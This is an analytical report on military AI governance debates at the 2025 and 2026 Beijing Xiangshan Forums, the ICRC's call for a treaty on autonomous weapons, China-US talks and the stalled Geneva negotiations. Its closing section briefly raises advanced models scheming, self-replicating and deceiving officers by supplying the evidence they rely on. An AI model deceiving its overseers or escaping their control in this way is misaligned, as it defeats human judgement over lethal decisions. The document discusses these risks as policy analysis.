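On technology in general, Saeed said, "Technological innovation cannot be stopped. What we can do is make it safe." The first sentence is too strong if it applies to weapons as well as research. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, and research on lasers continued. Governments can likewise forbid one use of image recognition without stopping anyone from improving the technology. The word "safe" is also ambiguous when applied to a weapon. A drone can reliably hit the targets its software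 selects even when those targets are people the law protects.

At the same seminar, You Guangrong said AI-powered equipment was blurring the line between military and civilian uses. A drone that finds diseased plants in a field has a camera, a navigation system and recognition software, and an army needs all three to find vehicles. You Guangrong concluded that countries should work together on governing AI and stay open to technology rather than isolate themselves.

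American officials conclude from the same fact that they should restrict exports of advanced chips, because a chip sold to a university may end up serving an army. China has used similar reasoning to restrict exports of some drones and drone parts since 2023. It has also deliberately blurred the line between civilian and military research. Researchers at Georgetown University found that China was drawing on universities and private companies for military AI more systematically than the United States was, according to Semafor. Other governments would find You's appeal for openness easier to accept if they could tell which Chinese laboratories work for the PLA.

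### Less time to talk

Lora Saalman, a senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), said in a video interview on the sidelines of the forum that AI and cyberattacks were accelerating conflicts and leaving less time for communication. She was worried about countries adopting "proactive defense", which generally means acting against a suspected attacker before the attack does damage. China Daily summarised the interview in *Lora Saalman* (2025).

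Suppose an army finds an intruder in the computers that control its missiles. The intruder may be spying or preparing to disable the missiles, and at first the army cannot tell which. If officers had a day to investigate, they could telephone the other side and look for more evidence. If an AI-driven attack could succeed within minutes, they might strike back at once. If the other side had only been spying, it would see the strike as an unprovoked attack.

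Saalman's worry also weakens Zhu's case for deterrence. A threat deters only if the opponent has time to understand it and back down, and faster weapons shorten that time on both sides. Panellists at the next forum, a year later, raised the same worry, saying that AI had dangerously compressed decision-making (Chu, 2026, *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*).

Saalman praised the forum as a place where countries can come to understand each other's positions. That can help before a crisis, because an officer who knows how the other side thinks is less likely to misread it. Officers with only minutes to decide would also need a working telephone line and rules agreed beforehand.

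In a plenary speech on 18 September, Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, described guidelines to reduce the risk of miscalculation at sea and in the air (Singapore Ministry of Defence, *Speech by Minister for Defence at 12th Xiangshan Forum Second Plenary*, 2025). ASEAN's defence ministers and their partners, who include China and the United States, have adopted these guidelines since 2017. Chan said that the ministers were now also looking at disruption from new technologies such as AI. He proposed no guidelines for uncrewed craft, but the existing ones could be a model. For example, two navies could agree how close their drones may come to each other's ships.

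Ministers mostly left AI to scholars in 2025. Chan seems to have been the only minister to raise it in the plenary sessions, and he gave it one sentence. Neither Jiang's long account of Dong's speech nor Laurie Chen's account mentions AI. The *Global Times* summarised speeches by the Vietnamese and Uruguayan defence ministers and a Russian deputy minister, also without mentioning AI. Dong did discuss AI in 2026, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026).

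### Gilles Carbonnier's case for a treaty

Gilles Carbonnier, the ICRC's vice-president, made the most detailed plenary remarks on AI. The year before, he had said only one sentence about autonomous weapons. He spoke on 19 September in the fourth plenary session, on regional peace. He spoke mainly about respect for international humanitarian law, and the ICRC has published the full text of his speech.

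Carbonnier said that people must not leave decisions over life and death "to sensors and algorithms alone". He called human control critical to judgement and accountability, and linked it to three rules of humanitarian law:

- Distinction: besides civilians, the law protects a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, so the right answer can change within seconds.
- Proportionality: commanders must not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They have to weigh unlike things, and the advantage of destroying a bridge may disappear once the enemy has retreated.
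- Precautions: attackers must do what they feasibly can to check the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. Someone has to be watching and able to intervene.

Accountability depends on people having made these judgements. Courts usually convict people of war crimes based on what they intended or knew. If a machine chose the victim, the officer who launched it and the programmer can both say that nobody could have foreseen the choice. This is why Carbonnier also mentioned predictability and explainability. An officer who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot judge whether using it is lawful, and investigators who cannot explain its choice will struggle to assign blame.

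Supporters of military AI can reply that frightened and tired soldiers kill civilians too, and that a well-tested machine might make fewer mistakes. In its 2025 submission, China asks for military AI to reduce civilian casualties. The reply is a reasonable one to any claim that machines will always be worse at telling soldiers from civilians, and Carbonnier offered no figures on that. It does not answer his point about accountability, because a machine cannot stand trial for the mistakes it still makes. His position also does not rule out AI that warns a pilot of a school near the target, since the pilot still decides.

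Humanitarian law already applies to new weapons, as Carbonnier said, but he also wanted a legally binding instrument with specific prohibitions and restrictions. General rules leave each army to decide how much human control is enough. A treaty could, for example, ban weapons that select people as targets by themselves. But the states with the most advanced weapons may refuse to join, and inspectors would struggle to check software. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute later called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate, according to the *South China Morning Post*. A treaty without the major powers might still influence them by making certain weapons harder to justify in public, though that is much less than Carbonnier asked for.

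He also asked armies to build humanitarian law into their manuals, training and operating procedures in peacetime. They could do this for AI without waiting for a treaty, for instance by specifying what a drone must do when it loses contact with its operator.

### A drone that loses its link

In a hypothetical case, an operator watches video from an armed drone above a road near the front and approves every target. The enemy jams the radio link, and the drone's camera then picks up a man carrying what could be a rifle or a hoe. The drone can fly home, or its software can decide whether the man is a combatant and fire.

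The second option would be unsafe even if the software were highly accurate. Suppose 1,000 adults use the road, 50 of them fighters, and the software recognises 90% of the fighters but mistakes 10% of the civilians for fighters. It would select 45 fighters and 95 civilians, so about two-thirds of the people it selects would be civilians, even though it classifies 90% of all the adults correctly. It may also fail to detect that a fighter has dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

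The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, so it would forbid the drone to fire. China's general principle leads to the same answer. In March 2026, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that people must keep all relevant weapon systems under control (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). He also said that letting algorithms determine life and death could erode accountability in war (The Truth International, *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*). Carbonnier could have said the same, although Jiang was responding to reports about American demands on AI companies and had an obvious reason to stress the danger.

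The answer is less clear under China's two classes of autonomous weapon. If the drone fires after losing its link, it is probably not "unacceptable", because a person controlled it for part of the task, its software is designed to distinguish fighters from civilians, and it does not learn by itself. But it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it while the jamming lasts. A Chinese commander could therefore find support in the working paper for either decision.

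The ICRC and China agree about drones that fly home whenever they lose contact, but they still disagree about drones that choose human targets while an operator can recall them.

The case matters because jamming is common in war. If an army's drones always go home when they lose contact, its enemy can defeat them with a radio transmitter. Commanders will therefore want drones that can finish an attack alone, especially in an army that aims to lead in military AI, as Zhu wants the PLA to do. China could show what it means by human control by publishing a rule for what its drones do when they lose contact.

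### How participants and the PLA described the discussions

Vietnam's People's Army Newspaper called the exchanges on emerging technology a key highlight in *12th Beijing Xiangshan Forum concludes*. Muhammad Faizal bin Abdul Rahman, a Singapore-based researcher who took part in the forum, noted that the international media hardly covered the sessions on governing such technology. He writes in Modern Diplomacy's *12th Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2025) that Chinese speakers promoted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and the action plan China added to it in July 2025.

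Faizal also writes that Chinese experts have described rules for military AI as essentially about just war, and have called balancing military aims with humanity an old principle of Chinese civilisation. The press reports don't mention this argument. He thinks China uses it to present itself as well placed to lead discussion of unclear areas of humanitarian law. The argument might make the law more welcome to people who see it as a Western product, but a shared respect for restraint is too general for an engineer to work out from it what the jammed drone should do.

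He also suspects that the hosts may have valued the ICRC's presence as an implicit criticism of the United States. The venue had a large photo wall about Chinese peacekeepers while Washington was cutting funding for UN peacekeeping. Participants talked quietly in the corridors about China's new plan for a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Some evidently had doubts about China's intentions that they preferred not to raise on stage.

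Morris and Gao judged that the forum was more about setting the agenda than having a genuine exchange. This is too harsh for the event as a whole, since the *Global Times* reported that the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong and an Israeli officer argued openly about Gaza on 17 September. The criticism is harder to rebut on AI, because no reporter described anyone challenging Zhu, You or another PLA speaker.

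A year later, Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Science looked back on earlier forums in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. He recalled the data scientist Lampros Stergioulas warning that military AI could become a global threat on the scale of nuclear weapons, and that states needed international agreements and transparent governance to prevent this. The dangers may be similar in scale, but the comparison offers little help with enforcement, because anyone can copy software unseen, leaving inspectors no material like uranium or plutonium to look for.

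Xie also described Carbonnier's appeal as a call for a binding international mechanism on AI and other frontier technologies that would keep lethal autonomous weapons under effective human control. The demand for a binding mechanism is notable in a PLA newspaper, but Xie left out the "specific prohibitions" that Carbonnier had asked for in 2025. Xie concluded that participants had reached a basic consensus on keeping military AI under human control and international rules.

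## What happened to these questions by December 2026

Chinese officials kept repeating the principles on military AI that speakers had called a consensus in September 2025. Over the next fifteen months, governments had several chances to turn such principles into rules but mostly did not take them. There is no sign that the forum influenced these events, many of which diplomats had already scheduled.

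### The white paper, the UN votes and REAIM

China published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025, ten weeks after the forum. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University notes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025) that the white paper was the first to devote a chapter to governing outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang expects China to become more active on arms control in these fields.

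China's white paper also argues that better missile defences and the military use of AI, space and cyberspace are upsetting strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first. This concern is understandable because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. If AI helped American analysts find Chinese missile launchers in satellite images, a first strike might destroy most of them, and missile defences might stop the few missiles that China could still fire. China's 2021 position paper had already covered strategic security, but the white paper made the concern part of China's general arms-control policy.

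Jiang reports specific objections to activities in space, such as using commercial satellites to intervene in other countries' wars, but he mentions no comparable rule for AI weapons.

Four days later, on 1 December, the UN General Assembly voted on two resolutions, which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook. One called on states to finish drafting elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". It passed with 164 votes in favour. China abstained, and the United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted against it. The other, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained.

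The Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of the first two REAIM summits, sponsored the resolution on military AI. China had refused to endorse the blueprint at the Seoul summit, but it did not oppose the same two governments at the United Nations. This supports the view that China cares a great deal about where states make the rules. The resolution was also less demanding than the blueprint, because it only arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

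The third REAIM summit, which the organisers had moved from September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and that China and the United States both declined. At the previous summit, in Seoul, 61 countries including the United States had endorsed the blueprint. Chinese scholars had complained that the United States used such non-binding norms to build up its own advantage, but it did not endorse the 2026 declaration.

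### Human control after Venezuela and Iran

On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, about American military AI. The Pentagon had reportedly demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and its forces had reportedly used AI tools extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry published Jiang's answer in two languages as *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*. He warned of "technological runaway" and said the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could one day come true.

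Jiang Bin also objected to giving AI too much influence over decisions about war, a broader concern than whether a person approves each strike. If software proposes targets, ranks them and estimates the civilian deaths, a commander who approves one every few seconds is formally in control but is hardly making the decisions. Jiang did not explain how much influence would be excessive. Where that limit falls matters for China too, because the PLA's own idea of intelligentised warfare gives AI a part in command decisions.

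The English version of his answer makes a firmer commitment to human control than the Chinese version. The English text says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", while the Chinese text says only that people should take the leading role in military uses of AI. Chinese officials have made the stronger statement in Chinese on other occasions, so the difference probably does not reflect a change of policy.

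Chinese experts were still discussing how to understand "meaningful human control" that summer. CISS, Tsinghua University's security research centre, held a seminar on 1 July with participants from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and the UN's disarmament research institute. They discussed that question and whether the legal duty to review new weapons applies to autonomous ones (CISS, 2026).

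### A dialogue between Beijing and Washington

At the 2025 forum, Lora Saalman had worried that AI would leave governments too little time to communicate in a crisis. In May 2026 the Chinese and American leaders met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials had held a first meeting of an earlier dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) recall in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

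It is unclear whether the new dialogue has met or will cover military uses. In September 2026 Chu reported that the two countries still disagreed about how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons.

Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua authors, advised the two governments not to rush into substantive military talks. He argued that nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much openness, and that neither side trusts the other or can easily verify the other's promises. He proposed starting with the 2024 Lima agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and asking Britain, France and Russia to accept the same principle. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

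Jiang wanted the two countries to prioritize the issue of AI and nuclear weapons. He proposed that they consider promising not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems, for instance by corrupting its data. He also suggested that they keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft, starting in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait. The Lima agreement does not address attacks on the AI in command systems. It requires that a human make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president could still order a strike because a hacked warning system had shown missiles that did not exist.

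Sun's caution is reasonable about promises nobody can check, but some measures require little openness. Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague, warned that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. If a software fault sent a Chinese drone towards an American ship, a Chinese officer could telephone to say so without revealing anything about the code. Jiang proposed procedures for such emergencies, perhaps modelled on civil aviation's accident investigations. The Americans would have to believe the call, so the two navies would need to agree on the procedure before a crisis.

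Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested something more ambitious in a lecture at Tsinghua, which Yang reported in *'Machine warfare is coming'*. He suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped that China and the United States would discuss it. The difficulty Sun described would be greatest with a moratorium, because each government would need to know what the other's laboratories were doing.

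### The treaty deadline passes

In 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their 2023 appeal for binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to the American news site Common Dreams, they said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people autonomously. They called the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, due in Geneva that November, the clearest available path to negotiations. States had discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for more than a decade.

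Support for negotiations was growing. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted just over 40 states in favour at the start of a meeting in March 2026 and more than 70 by the end. Bruun and colleagues also found growing support for a two-tier agreement, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and restrict all others. China had proposed a similar structure in 2022, but states still disagreed about which weapons to ban.

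They also disagreed about the word "lethal". In 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most states wanted to remove it, and some warned that the word could create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. For example, a drone that attacks power stations on its own might kill nobody directly.

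The expert group working on the subject adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report heavily watered down. He is not a neutral observer, because he writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of the November conference.

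A clear majority there backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still included a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

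The conference agreed to draw up a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The result may not be legally binding, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might take a more negative view. States had missed the 2026 deadline and deleted wording that described what Gilles Carbonnier had asked for in Beijing the year before.

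Løvold and the Associated Press both identify Russia and the United States as the main obstacles, and neither accuses China of blocking the text. This is weak evidence that China wanted a treaty, because a government with doubts can stay quiet while another vetoes the text. China's position will be easier to judge if the treaty's supporters negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and China has joined neither treaty.

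### The 13th forum

The 13th forum met on 15–17 September 2026, after the expert group finished its report and two months before the Geneva conference. *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (Feng and Li, 2026) gives attendance as about 2,000, compared with about 1,800 registrations in 2025.

On the first day of the 2026 forum, one of six "high-end interviews" was about the international security governance of AI, according to China Military Online. The next afternoon, participants in a parallel session spent nearly four hours on the risks and regulation of military applications of emerging technologies. In 2025 the organisers had held separate sessions on technology governance and changing forms of war. Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Science wrote in the *PLA Daily* that AI carried more weight on the 2026 agenda. The programme alone does not clearly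 show this, since five events in 2025 had featured AI or technology. Xinhua's *China keeps dialogue open among parties at Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2026) also reports eight closed-door seminars, so reporters may have missed part of the debate.

Zhao Haitao, who heads the Academy of Military Science's institute of military law, moderated the session on emerging technologies. He began by contrasting the rapid development of military AI and uncrewed systems with the large gaps in their regulation, Xinhua reported. Lampros Stergioulas, who had warned in earlier discussions of a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons, said AI could contribute to biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also thought military AI lacked routine supervision. This was his third visit, according to Feng and Shen (2026) in *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*.

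Obaid Al Ketbi, a former assistant minister in the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates, wanted international standards for controlling AI. He said that small and medium-sized Middle Eastern states hoped to use new defence technology to protect their territory but worried about becoming dependent on it. China's offer to share AI with the Global South does not remove this worry, because a country that buys Chinese drones may still depend on China for software updates.

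Guo Xiaobing, an arms-control researcher at a Chinese state think tank, said in remarks reported by the *PLA Daily* that the methods of nuclear arms control are hard to apply to the new technologies. These technologies develop quickly, have civilian uses and involve many different actors, he said, so rules lag behind and inspectors struggle to verify compliance. The difficulties he described help explain the limited progress in Geneva, although states can still agree on a ban in principle without solving them.

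Senior officials said more about AI than they had in 2025. According to CNA, Defence Minister Dong Jun called for greater dialogue as rivalries over AI and outer space grew, though none of the six priorities Feng and Li list from his speech is specifically about AI. Chu reported that Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, told the forum building an international order was more urgent than the question of who would be the most powerful. Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, was worried about AI speeding up decisions while disinformation destroyed public trust. Representatives of Bangladesh, Malaysia and Laos also expressed concern.

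Jürg Lauber, a vice-president of the ICRC, said that human judgement and control were becoming more important as weapons became more autonomous. He also spoke about AI's benefits. Chu's short article does not report whether Lauber repeated Carbonnier's call for a treaty.

The Pentagon's principal director for China led the American delegation, according to Global Times' *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026). The director ranked above the attaché who led it in 2025, below the 2024 leader, and level with the 2023 leader. The newspaper thought the change would allow practical policy discussions but warned that it did not mean a fundamental change in American strategy. Reports of the AI discussions do not name any American speakers.

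### Giving up control and losing it

Chinese and American experts in unofficial talks have also discussed the risk of losing control of advanced AI, according to Xiao and colleagues. Sun listed it among the risks that no country can deal with alone.

At the 2025 forum, Song Haitao predicted a conscious "super AI", but reporters did not quote him as saying that it might escape control. At the 2026 forum, Shang Shimin, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, told a parallel session that humans were unknowingly giving up control of technology, according to the *PLA Daily*. Shang was describing a danger that comes from what people do, for example when officers stop checking a program's advice because it is usually right, rather than from an AI system getting around the limits people set.

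Some Chinese security scholars connect that danger with war. Jiang lists scheming and self-replication by advanced models among the things that could escalate a conflict. Requiring officers to examine the evidence before approving a target would make them less likely to give up control in the way Shang described. But this rule would offer little protection against a model that had learned to deceive them, because the model might also be supplying the evidence.
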